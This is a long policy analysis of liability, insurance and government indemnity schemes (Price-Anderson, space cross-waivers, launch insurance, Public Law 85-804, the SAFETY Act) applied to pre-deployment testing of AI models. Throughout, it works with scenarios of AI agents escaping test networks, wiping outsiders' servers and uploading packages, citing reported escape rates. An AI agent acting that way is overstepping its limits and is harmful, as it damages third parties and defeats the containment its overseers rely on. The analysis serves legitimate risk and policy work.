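The Department of Energy can fine a contractor only for breaking a binding safety rule. A similar system for AI tests would need such rules, but CAISI's network practices are voluntary. The government would also have to enforce the rules against organizations it depends on. If only three evaluators can run a difficult test, an official may hesitate to punish one of them severely.

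The existing indemnity would not cover an ordinary AI accident, even at a national laboratory. Suppose laboratory contractors test whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, and the model escapes and wipes a company's servers. This would not be a nuclear accident under the act, because the damage does not come from radioactive material.

### Subsidy and moral hazard

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not have to insure against the largest accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for the same accident in the United States would be capped at about $48 billion, assuming the pool paid separately for each reactor. Victims would have to ask Congress for the other $42 billion.

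Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008, or $57 million a year for 95 reactors. The estimates depend on how likely a huge accident is, and there have been too few accidents to measure that.

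The other criticism is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. A cap may reduce the incentive to take care less than it seems, because a company can never pay more than it has. The evaluator in the hypothetical accident, with its $15 million, is an extreme example. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a cap well above a company's likely assets, combined with compulsory insurance, makes more money available than unlimited liability would.

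Operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a reactor worth billions, and every operator may have to pay for another's mistake. The industry therefore set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island to inspect its members. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and two top executives lost their jobs.

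Insurers inspect reactors too, and charge more for those that look riskier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 1981 analysis of their premiums, which implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This suggests that insurers can price a risk without much data, although they only had to price losses below their policy limits.

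### Proposals for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, so a victim could not sue an evaluator for such an event. The proposal would cap developers' liability and require them to buy insurance. Trout argues that without this requirement, the developers that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they spend less on precautions and move faster.

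That insurance would not cover losses too large for private insurers. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity. A developer would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about how likely various disasters are. The fees would help fund safety research. Trout criticizes the original nuclear indemnity because its fees depended on a reactor's power, so an operator could not reduce them by running the reactor more safely. But a fee for each training run could have a similar weakness for tests, because a developer would pay the same whether or not its evaluator checked the network, unless the government also charged for each test.

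Later proposals are closer to Price-Anderson's layered structure. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS, describes an industry coalition's proposal in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would backstop both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a system but to collect data on AI incidents before setting the amounts.

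The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special treatment, because existing policies already pay some claims and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government's layer would never pay out, so it would cost nothing. That is too optimistic, because companies may take less care if they expect the government to cover the largest losses, even if it never does. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop could create severe moral hazard. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, some people in government and the AI industry oppose a liability shield because they think exposure to claims makes developers manage risks properly.

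The people making these proposals also have interests in the outcome. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, and Fathom funded the CSIS report, which recommends the kind of independent verification that Fathom promotes.

### Would the nuclear model fit?

A pool works best with many members. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had to fund a $15 billion pool, each would owe up to $2.5 billion, about 16 times a reactor's share. Some of them could afford that, but a smaller developer could not. Equal shares would also be harder to justify, because one developer's tests may be far more hazardous than another's.

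The first layer, private insurance, is also a problem. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* quotes the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, as saying that the multibillion-dollar cover the largest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Congress could follow the 1957 act and require only as much insurance as the market offers, but the pool or the government would then have to cover more.

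Nuclear insurers began without an accident record, so the lack of one does not rule out insuring AI. But reactors change little over decades, while the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Last year's losses may therefore be a poor guide to next year's models. The paper suggests that insurers use performance tests instead, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. Pre-deployment testing would then provide the information insurers need to cover that testing.

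Deciding which events count may also be hard. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what an "AI incident" is. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck had a similar dispute with its insurers over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's $1.4 billion loss, and they did not settle until January 2024. A law that covered any damage by an AI agent during a pre-deployment test would be easier to apply than one for AI catastrophes in general, since the parties would at least know which tests they had run.

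Harm should be easier to trace in tests than in most uses of AI. If thousands of people use a model, its contribution to any one loss may be impossible to prove. In a test, the model and network are known, and there is usually a log of what the agent did. But victims do not have that log, as the breaches during Irregular's tests showed, so a compensation scheme would need a duty to preserve logs and notify victims.

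### The accident under the nuclear rules

If Congress applied either set of rules to AI tests, with the same amounts, and the outsider proved its loss, the evaluator's mistake would not prevent the outsider from being paid.

| Rules | Who pays $100 million | Who pays $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor layers, 95 members | The developer's insurer | The insurer pays $500 million, and each member pays $15.8 million |
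| Reactor layers, six developers | The developer's insurer | The insurer pays $500 million, and each developer pays $250 million |
| Energy Department indemnity | The government | The government |

With only six members, the annual limit of $24.7 million would be far too low, because the outsider would have to wait about 10 years for its last payment. If the developer that supplied the model went bankrupt and could not pay its share, each of the other five members would have to pay $300 million instead of $250 million.

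The government could pay both losses in full under the Energy Department's indemnity, since the losses are well below $16.6 billion. The evaluator would keep its $15 million and the developer would pay nothing, because the indemnity covers anyone who is liable. If the evaluator were a non-profit that had received a $1 million fee for the test, its fines could not exceed that fee, even if its gross negligence had caused the $2 billion accident.

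## Spaceflight: cross-waivers and insurance set by calculated risk

The Price-Anderson Act deals mainly with claims by the public. Space agencies and launch companies also had to decide what they would owe one another if one destroyed another's hardware, and they mostly agreed to waive such claims. The partners in the International Space Station did this through a treaty and a chain of contracts. American law requires similar waivers for commercial launches. It also requires launch companies to buy insurance against claims by outsiders, with the amount based on a government estimate of how much damage a launch could do.

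### The space station's cross-waiver

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and member states of the European Space Agency signed the intergovernmental agreement on the International Space Station in 1998. Article 16 contains the cross-waiver, which NASA passes on to its own partners and contractors through a federal regulation, Part 1266 (eCFR, *Cross-Waiver of Liability*, 2008).

Anyone who signs an agreement with NASA for work on the International Space Station gives up claims against the other signatories, the other partner states, the contractors and customers of these parties, and the employees of all of them. The waiver covers injuries, damaged property, lost profits and indirect losses, whatever the legal basis of the claim. It applies only if both the source of the damage and the person or property harmed were involved in station work, which includes design, testing and training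 on the ground.

In July 2021, for example, a newly docked Russian module fired its thrusters by mistake and spun the station around one and a half times. If the strain had broken equipment in the Japanese laboratory, Japan would have had to pay for the repairs. But if a rocket carrying station supplies fell on a farm, the farmer could still sue, because the farmer isn't involved in the station.

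Contractors build most of the hardware, so a waiver that bound only the agencies would have little effect. Each signatory must therefore require its contractors and customers to waive the same claims, and to require the same of their own contractors, down to the smallest supplier. Suppose a company flying an experiment for NASA buys a battery that catches fire and ruins a European experiment. The European agency cannot sue the battery's supplier, even though the two have no contract with each other.

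Part 1266 lists six kinds of claim that the waiver does not cover:

- claims between a signatory and its own contractors, or among those contractors;
- claims by an injured person, or by the family of someone who died;
- claims for damage caused by willful misconduct;
- intellectual property claims;
- claims for damage that results from a signatory's failure to pass the waiver on to its contractors;
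- claims that a signatory failed to perform its obligations under the agreement.

Gross negligence is not on NASA's list of exceptions, so a partner cannot sue even over extreme carelessness. NIST's consortium agreement is stricter, since its indemnity does not protect the government from the consequences of its own gross negligence. The last exception on NASA's list could weaken the waiver, because a lawyer can describe almost any accident as a failure to do the promised work properly. But the regulation calls for reading the waiver broadly, which should keep this exception narrow.

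### Why unequal partners accepted it

The partners contributed very different amounts. NASA has the right to use 76.6 percent of the shared resources in the non-Russian part of the station, while Canada, which supplied the station's robotic arm, has 2.3 percent. The official purpose of the waiver is to encourage participation. A mistake with the arm could wreck hardware worth many times what Canada had invested, but under the waiver, the most Canada could lose from damage to its partners' hardware or its own was the amount it had invested, which it knew beforehand.

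The United States had more hardware at risk and gave up more valuable claims. But it could hardly have collected tens of billions of dollars from Canada, and it needed protection too, because its shuttles were to carry other partners' modules into orbit. The waiver also meant that the partners didn't have to buy liability insurance for damage to one another's equipment, or sue each other during a project that none of them could finish alone.

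Russia accepted a cross-waiver that the other partners had already agreed to. It was also Article 16 of an earlier agreement between the United States, Canada, Japan and the European states, according to an older version of NASA's rule, *Cross-Waiver of Liability*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Insurance for commercial launches

Where the law on commercial launches applies, it overrides NASA's rule. A company needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket from the United States. The license requires the company, its customers and all their contractors to waive claims against one another for property damage and for injuries to their employees. An injured employee can still sue another participant, but her employer has to reimburse that participant. The government also joins the waiver, but only for losses above the insurance that the launch company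 must buy for government property.

For outsiders, the law has three layers of payment. The first is liability insurance up to the "maximum probable loss". The FAA calculates this within 90 days of receiving the necessary information, following the rules in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*. For damage to outsiders, it is the largest loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million:

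maximum probable loss = the largest L for which P(loss ≥ L) ≥ 1/10,000,000

Suppose the FAA finds that a launch has a 1-in-1-million chance of causing at least $60 million of damage to outsiders, a 1-in-10-million chance of at least $150 million, and a 1-in-50-million chance of at least $600 million. The company must then insure outsiders' claims for $150 million, because the threshold for those claims is 1 in 10 million. For government property and personnel the threshold is 1 in 100,000, so the company does not have to insure them against rarer accidents.

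The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* limits the required insurance to $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for damage to government property. If insurers worldwide offer less than that at a reasonable cost, the company need only buy the amount they offer.

The policy must cover the launch company, the customers, the government and all the contractors, so a small supplier does not need its own policy. The insurer must pay even if one of these parties goes bankrupt or the launch company stops paying its premiums. After paying a victim, the insurer cannot sue a careless contractor to recover the money. There is an exception if the government or its agents caused the damage through willful misconduct. These terms would remove several weaknesses in an AI evaluator's insurance.

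### The government's conditional promise

In the second layer, the government may pay successful claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches*, a report by Congress's auditors, put the inflation-adjusted limit at about $2.7 billion in 2012. GAO later estimated $3.1 billion for 2017, which seems to be the latest official estimate. Consumer prices have risen by about a third since 2017, so the limit is probably around $4 billion in 2026.

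Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) describes this layer as a mechanism for Congress to vote on whether to pay, which is more accurate than the industry's term, "indemnification". Because the government owes nothing until Congress provides the money, officials have not promised money that Congress might refuse, and so do not violate the Anti-Deficiency Act.

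Under the current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan after a court's decision indicates that claims may exceed the insurance. If the plan needs new money or legal authority, the Senate must consider it within 60 days of continuous session, with at most 10 hours of debate on the resolution and no amendments. The statute sets no such deadline for the House.

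The statute is also inconsistent about the amount. It adjusts the general limit for inflation, but a compensation plan for a single accident "may not be for more than $1,500,000,000", with no mention of inflation. A president who followed this wording could not ask for the full $4 billion, though Congress could pass a separate law.

The government can also pay from the first dollar if insurers usually exclude a risk and the launch company cannot buy cover for it at a reasonable price. A similar rule for AI tests would help with the AI exclusions that insurers are now adding, although it too would depend on a vote in Congress.

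The launch company is responsible again for claims above the government's limit. It doesn't have to insure this third layer, so victims depend on whatever the company owns.

The government layer appears never to have paid. Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield (2025), in *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, report that nobody had invoked it by the time Congress renewed it in 2015, and no payment since then is publicly known. They count 730 licensed launches between January 1989 and September 2024. This is a good safety record, but it means nobody has seen how Congress would vote after a disaster. According to Tolliver and colleagues, insurers have long assumed Congress would pay.

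The promise is also temporary, covering only launches whose license applications are complete by September 30, 2028. Congress has extended the deadline nine times since 1999, sometimes by only a year. Supporters argue that without the promise, American companies would lose business to foreign competitors with more generous government cover. GAO found it unclear whether customers would switch, so there is little evidence of how much the promise affects participation.

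### When debris lands in another country

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for damage that its space objects do to other countries, even if a private company launched them. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) says that these treaty duties were part of the motivation for the 1988 act that created the insurance rules for launch companies.

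The launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was careless, but for damage in space the other state has to prove fault. If several states launch an object together, the injured state can claim the whole sum from any one of them. The convention sets no cap. The victim's government makes the claim and negotiates for her. If the two governments cannot agree within a year, either can ask for a claims commission, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed to be bound.

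The convention does not cover the launching state's own citizens. In March 2024, a piece of metal from a pallet of old batteries discarded from the space station went through the roof of a house in Naples, Florida. The family claimed more than $80,000 from NASA. If the metal had hit a house in Canada, the Canadian government could have demanded compensation without proving negligence, whereas the Florida family would have had to prove in a suit under the FTCA that a federal employee was careless. With an escaped AI agent, victims abroad would be worse off than those in the United States, because the FTCA excludes foreign injuries and no treaty provides compensation instead.

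Canada made such a claim after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit on January 24, 1978, and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. The search and cleanup cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million of this, leaving out expenses such as regular salaries that it would have paid anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability, and Canada accepted this as a full settlement.

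Canada thus recovered half its claim and about a fifth of its costs, more than three years after the crash. The two governments could have argued for much longer, because the convention defines damage as death, injury or harm to property, and the debris had fallen mostly on empty land. Canada argued that radioactive contamination was damage to property because it made the land unfit for use. Even under a treaty that made fault irrelevant, victims of AI tests could face a similar argument over whether corrupted data counts as damage.

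### The accident under the launch rules

Suppose Congress applied the launch rules to AI tests, with the developer as the license holder and the evaluator as its contractor. The maximum probable loss is $150 million, and the developer has bought that much insurance. An outsider harmed by a test would still have to win in court. It could recover only for tangible property, because the FAA's rules define property damage that way, so assume that its whole loss is destroyed equipment.

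| Loss and decision by Congress | Insurer pays | Government pays | Left to the developer and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, no vote needed | $100 million | nothing | nothing |
| $2 billion, Congress pays up to the adjusted limit | $150 million | $1.85 billion | nothing |
| $2 billion, Congress approves a plan for $1.5 billion | $150 million | $1.5 billion | $350 million |
| $2 billion, Congress refuses | $150 million | nothing | $1.85 billion |

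After the small accident, the outsider is paid in full, and the evaluator keeps its $15 million because the developer's policy covers it too. After the large one, the result depends on a vote in Congress, held when everyone already knows who was careless and who would benefit. Congress might well hesitate to spend $1.85 billion on an accident caused by a rich AI developer and an evaluator that forgot to close a network connection. If it refused and the developer could not pay, the outsider would bear most of the loss. The nuclear industry's pool would pay the $2 billion without a vote.

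### A cross-waiver for AI tests

A cross-waiver would settle most claims between the developer, the institute and the evaluator. If the agent damaged equipment belonging to one of them, they would not have to spend months finding out whether the model or the network was the main cause. If they had to extend the waiver to their contractors, it would cover the cloud host too.

An American institute could probably sign a cross-waiver more easily than an indemnity, because waiving a claim does not commit public money. It would still need legal authority to waive the government's claims. NASA's regulation cites statutes for this authority, but CAISI has no permanent statute of its own and might have to ask Congress for one.

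The outsider would gain nothing from the waiver, which neither binds it nor provides money to compensate it. A developer that had paid the outsider could probably still claim a contribution from the evaluator, because NASA's waiver applies only where the damaged property was involved in the joint work, and the outsider's equipment was not. Parties that wanted to prevent this would have to waive contribution claims explicitly.

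The exception for intellectual property would also matter far more in AI testing than on the space station. If the parties copied NASA's wording, an evaluator that carelessly leaked the model's weights could still face a claim for billions of dollars. Developers would probably insist on keeping that claim, and a small evaluator would then need a liability cap.

The exception for unperformed obligations could be more useful, because it could make the waiver's protection depend on taking precautions, as a good safe harbor would. If the contract included the network check that Anthropic now requires, an evaluator that skipped it might remain liable for the consequences. The parties would need to state this clearly in the contract, because a court that read the waiver broadly might decide otherwise.

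### Can anyone calculate the probable loss?

The FAA relies on physics to estimate launch risk because the industry has had too few accidents to measure a 1-in-10-million risk directly. An applicant must supply the rocket's trajectory, propellants, possible impact locations and flight safety system, which takes about 100 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Renews Financial Checks for Licensed Space Launch Companies*. The agency can then estimate where debris would fall and how many people live there. But GAO warned that one of the FAA's tools did not suit certain launches and could give misleading results.

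No comparable theory predicts where an escaped AI agent will go. It may attack a company because of the company's name, as Claude did, or upload a package that strangers install. The damage from such a package depends on who installs it and how good their backups are.

An analyst can do part of the calculation from test records. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 reached a real organization, so a series of 1,000 runs with the same fault would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one escape. To find the maximum probable loss at the FAA's threshold, the analyst would also have to know how much damage the worst one in roughly 420,000 escapes would do. Any answer would be a guess, because only a few escapes are public and most caused little damage. A properly checked network should make escapes rarer, but the analyst still wouldn't know how expensive the worst one would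 be.

A guess that was too low would also shift costs to the public. If the institute set the figure at $20 million instead of $150 million, insurance would pay only $20 million of the small loss, and Congress would have to vote on the other $80 million.

A looser threshold, such as 1 in 1,000, would be more realistic because the analyst would need to estimate only how much damage the worst one in about 42 escapes would do. A few years of honest incident reports might be enough for that. But the developer would have to insure against fewer disasters, so more of the risk would fall on the government or on the developer's own assets. Until the reports exist, Congress could require a fixed amount of insurance, or only as much as the market offers, as the nuclear and launch laws have done.

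## Public Law 85-804 and the SAFETY Act: protection for defense and security technology

A launch company that faces a huge claim has to wait for Congress to vote on paying it. Some defense contractors have a firmer promise, because Public Law 85-804, from 1958, lets the heads of certain agencies indemnify them without a limit on the amount or a vote by Congress. The Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act, costs the government much less because it protects companies by limiting what victims can collect. It also provides special protection for technology still being tested.

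### An indemnity without a limit

Public Law 85-804 (*National Defense Contracts* in the U.S. Code) lets the president authorize agencies with national defense functions to make contracts without following the usual contracting laws, if he thinks this would help the national defense. This power applies only during a national emergency and the six months after it. The limit has mattered little because at least one declared emergency has been in force since 1979.

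President Eisenhower gave the power to the Defense Department and several other agencies in Executive Order 10789. At first they could promise only money that Congress had already provided. Paragraph 1A, which President Nixon added in 1971, lifts that restriction for indemnities against risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". Public Law 85-804 provides the statutory authority that the Anti-Deficiency Act requires for such promises. The order does not list the risks that qualify, so each contract must define them.

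The standard clause is *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. The clause covers third-party claims for death, injury and property damage, including the contractor's legal costs. It also covers damage to the contractor's and the government's property, but not lost profits. The contractor is protected even if its negligence caused the accident.

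The clause sets no maximum, whereas the Energy Department's nuclear indemnity is capped at $16.6 billion. For most other commitments above $150 million under Public Law 85-804, an agency must notify Congress and wait until it has been in session for 60 days. The FAR's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions* (2026) exempts indemnities from this requirement.

### Applying for the indemnity

A contractor applies for indemnification to the contracting officer, the official who manages its contract. Under the FAR's *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks*, it must define the risk and explain how the work exposes it to that risk. It must also disclose all applicable insurance, including limits, deductibles and exclusions, and give information on the cost of additional insurance.

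The contracting officer can refuse the request. If she recommends it, she must send the head of the agency a mutually agreed definition of the risk. She must also state that the indemnity would help the national defense, that the contractor is following the government's safety requirements, and that a claim could exceed the financial protection reasonably available. Only the head of the agency can approve the request. Schwabe's *FAR Part 50* (2025) shows that a 2025 rewrite of the FAR kept these rules.

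NASA's *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks* tells contractors to apply six months before they need the indemnity. A standing contract that covered a series of tests would avoid this delay for each new model, as it would with a British indemnity.

The FAR does not set a minimum amount of insurance. The agency head decides how much the contractor must carry, after considering what insurers offer and at what price. The government then pays only what insurance does not, and the contractor pays its own deductible. If the contractor's insurance later shrinks, the government's share does not grow. For example, if an AI evaluator has a $10 million policy when the agency head signs, and the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the next renewal, the evaluator would have to pay that $10 million itself after an accident.

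The clause has an exception for willful misconduct or lack of good faith by the contractor's "principal officials". These are the people who run all or most of the business, all or most of the contract work at one site, or a major industrial operation. An evaluator's director is probably a principal official, but a technician who forgets to close a network connection is not.

The exception is also narrow, because it does not apply to outsiders' claims. If the director deliberately ordered staff to skip the network check, the evaluator would have to pay for the government's wrecked servers and its own. But the government would still use public money to cover the outsider's claim, even though the wrong was deliberate. It could not recover that money by taking over the outsider's claim against the evaluator, because the exception does not extend to claims acquired this way.

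### Two contracts with the indemnity

The contractor that operates Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York for the Energy Department has the standard clause in its contract. There appears to be no public record of a payment under it. If the laboratory's staff tested an AI model and it escaped, the clause would help only if its definition of the risk covered that kind of accident.

Under the other contract, the Army indemnified the company KBR in 2003 for restoring Iraq's oil industry. Soldiers guarding a water plant there were exposed to sodium dichromate, a toxic chemical that prevents corrosion. In 2012 a jury in Oregon ordered KBR to pay 12 of them about $85 million, most of it in punitive damages. An appeals court later threw out the verdict because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over KBR. The government had meanwhile refused to cover KBR's legal costs, and KBR sued for them.

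A large company can survive such a dispute, but a small evaluator might run out of money before it is resolved. The standard clause lets the government help by taking over the defense of a claim or paying the victim directly, but does not require it to do either. The head of the agency must also find every payment "just and reasonable".

The KBR case also supports the complaint that these indemnities are too secret. The public learned of the Army's promise mainly through the soldiers' lawsuit. Public Law 85-804 requires agencies to disclose their actions under it unless disclosure would harm national security. An agency could use that exception for a classified test of an AI model, so taxpayers might not learn of an indemnity until the government owed a large sum under it.

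The FAR partly addresses the complaint about cost. An agency may not use its power in a way that encourages "carelessness and laxity", or when it has another adequate legal authority. The head of the agency must also take personal responsibility for each approval. But these checks apply before an accident and do not limit what the government pays after one, and an official who badly wants a test done may not look hard for reasons to refuse.

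### Could the Commerce Department use it for AI tests?

Executive Order 10789 (paragraph 21) and the FAR both list the Commerce Department as an authorized agency. CAISI is part of that department, so the secretary of commerce could indemnify an evaluator against the escape of an AI agent if the test would help the national defense. That case would be fairly easy to make for a test of whether a model can attack networks or help build weapons. Presidents have interpreted national defense broadly. In April 2020, President Trump gave the same power to the Department of Veterans Affairs for contracts to fight COVID-19.

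Since 2003, a civilian agency has needed advice from the secretary of homeland security and approval from the director of the Office of Management and Budget before indemnifying anything that the SAFETY Act could cover. An evaluation that looks for ways terrorists might misuse a model could well fall into this category. Commerce might therefore need both the advice and the approval, even though the SAFETY Act would not protect the evaluator in an accident.

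It is less clear whether an unpaid research agreement, such as a CRADA, could include the indemnity. Paragraph 3 of the order supports including it, because the paragraph covers "agreements of all kinds", including those for research on services useful to the national defense, and does not require the government to pay for the research.

Indemnifying a CRADA partner under Public Law 85-804 raises two difficulties. First, the CRADA statute forbids a laboratory from giving money to its non-federal partner, and paying an indemnity would do that, though Commerce could argue that Public Law 85-804 overrides other laws on contracts. Second, the FAR's procedure is for purchases, so it does not directly apply to a CRADA, although paragraph 22 of the order lets the secretary write regulations for the department. No unpaid research agreement with this indemnity appears to be public, so the argument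 for using it is plausible but untested.

Commerce could avoid the problem by buying the test from the evaluator under an ordinary contract. The evaluator could then make the developer its subcontractor and, with the government's written approval, pass the indemnity on. A memorandum of understanding that created no legal duties would not be enough.

### What the SAFETY Act protects

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it worried that companies would not sell equipment such as bomb detectors if one failure could lead to thousands of lawsuits. In *About Us*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still says the act is meant to prevent fear of liability from keeping life-saving technology off the market.

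A company can ask DHS to designate its product or service as a qualified anti-terrorism technology. *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), in the U.S. Code, lists the criteria, which include how well the technology works, how large or unpredictable the company's liability could be, and whether the company would be unlikely to deploy it without protection. DHS can weigh these criteria as it sees fit.

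The company, which the act calls the seller, must carry as much liability insurance as DHS requires. DHS cannot require more than insurers worldwide offer, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the technology's price. That amount also caps what the seller can owe for all claims from one terrorist attack. If DHS requires $10 million of insurance and the attack causes $2 billion of damage, the seller and its insurer together owe at most $10 million. Unlike the nuclear rules, the act provides no industry pool or public money to cover the remaining damage.

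Victims must sue in federal court, under a single federal cause of action (legal basis for suing). The court mostly applies the law of the state where the attack happened, but it cannot award punitive damages or interest for the period before judgment. Victims can claim for pain and suffering only if they were physically hurt. The court reduces their award by whatever they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance.

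DHS interprets the act to mean that victims can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers. This resembles the legal channeling that many countries use for nuclear accidents, but with much less money available to compensate victims. The statute's wording does not settle whether DHS is right. MGM Resorts tried to rely on a similar reading after a gunman fired from its Las Vegas hotel into a concert in 2017. Although MGM was not the seller, it argued that it was protected because the concert's security company had SAFETY Act approval, and it sued more than 1,000 victims to get a court to agree. The case settled for up to $800 million, leaving the question open.

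### Certification and the government contractor defense

Designation limits a seller's liability, and a second approval, certification, may eliminate it. Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson (2026), in *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, describe the two approvals as "significantly limiting or eliminating" liability. Before certifying a technology, DHS reviews its design and must conclude that it performs as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use.

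Certification gives the seller a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. This defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its copilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if:

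- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning behind the defense is that the government chooses between safety and performance, and a jury should not undo that choice by holding the supplier liable. The SAFETY Act presumes that the defense applies, and a victim can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told DHS. The seller can use the defense even if its customer was a private company.

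Without certification, the ordinary defense would do little to protect the developer or the evaluator in the invented accident. The government did not approve precise specifications for the developer's model. It did approve the test plan, but the evaluator departed from that plan by leaving the connection open. The evaluator would have a better argument if the institute had specified an open connection and the evaluator had followed that specification exactly, after warning of any dangers the institute did not know about.

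### Protection for technology under test

A company often cannot show that a security technology works without trying it in public. DHS therefore created the Developmental Testing and Evaluation designation, in section 25.4(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2006). It gives a technology under test most of the protection of a full designation, including the liability cap. As with a full designation, the seller must carry insurance and seek cross-waivers from its contractors and customers.

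DHS can attach conditions that it would not normally place on a finished product. It can restrict where and how the seller uses the technology, with the seller's agreement, and can end the designation at any time by notifying the seller. The protection applies only to attacks during the designation's term, which should last no longer than a reasonable test requires, and normally no more than 36 months. For comparison, *Approved Technologies* includes a five-year certification for the security program at a San Diego baseball stadium.

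DHS does not appear to publish a total number of testing designations. One version of *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* lists ten from December 2017 to January 2019. They include designations for stadium security, a mail scanner, an explosives detector and two software products. Their terms range from 11 months to a little over 37, and half are slightly longer than 36 months, so DHS evidently treats 36 months as a guideline. The explosives detector received two consecutive designations, which together lasted almost four years. DHS still uses the designation, and the newest version of the list shows that a security consultancy received one in July 2026.

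These numbers are small and do not show whether the companies would have gone ahead without protection. Most of the technologies also seem unlikely to cause a disaster on their own, and the larger danger is that they fail to stop one.

AI testing partly fits the SAFETY Act, whose rules cover software and services, including threat assessments and vulnerability studies. The rules also treat an independent laboratory that tests a designated technology as the seller's contractor, so an outside evaluator could share the seller's protection. But the technology must have the specific purpose of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. A general-purpose model would probably not qualify unless its developer had adapted it for a task such as detecting attacks.

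An evaluator might do better to seek the designation for its own testing service. Suppose it tests whether models can help people make biological weapons, and wrongly reports that one is safe. A terrorist then uses that model in an attack, and the victims sue the evaluator. The designation could cap the evaluator's liability, as long as DHS accepted that the service was a defense against such attacks.

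### Why an escaped model is not terrorism

None of the SAFETY Act's protections apply until the secretary of homeland security determines that an "act of terrorism" has occurred. The secretary cannot delegate this decision, and no secretary appears ever to have made such a determination, even after the Las Vegas shooting. A qualifying act of terrorism must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States or to certain American aircraft and ships abroad, and use or attempt to use methods "designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss".

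The SAFETY Act's definition of an act of terrorism does not require a political motive, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could apply it to an attack by an ordinary criminal. A break-in by an escaped model is much harder to fit into the definition, because neither the developer nor the evaluator meant to hurt anyone. A lawyer might argue that the model's hacking tools were designed to cause loss, whatever the testers intended. But the act must also be unlawful, and the break-in might not be, since the main federal hacking law requires intent.

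The remaining problem, which even a generous secretary could not easily solve, is that the act covers claims only where someone deployed the technology to defend against, respond to, or recover from an attack. In the hypothetical accident, the technology under test itself caused the damage. The testing designation would therefore protect a company whose experimental bomb detector missed a bomb, but not an evaluator whose experimental agent wiped a third party's servers.

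### The $2 billion accident under both laws

Public Law 85-804 has no such requirement. It covers both accidents and attacks, provided that the secretary of commerce approved the clause beforehand and the contract defines the risk broadly enough. For example, a definition that covered "unplanned actions of an AI agent during testing" would include an agent that escaped by itself, but one limited to "attacks by hostile parties" would not. The outsider's claim would also have to involve property, so the government might refuse to reimburse the cost of investigating the break-in.

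The table ignores deductibles and assumes that the outsider can collect its whole loss from either the developer or the evaluator. The developer can pay but has no insurance for the accident, while the evaluator has a $10 million policy that applies. The last two rows show a terrorist attack that causes the same damage. In those rows, the evaluator is the seller, and the court accepts DHS's view that victims can sue nobody else involved with the technology.

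| Event and protection | Insurer pays | Government pays | Developer and evaluator pay | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, no protection | $10 million | nothing | $1.99 billion | nothing |
| Accident, Public Law 85-804 clause for both | $10 million | $1.99 billion | nothing | nothing |
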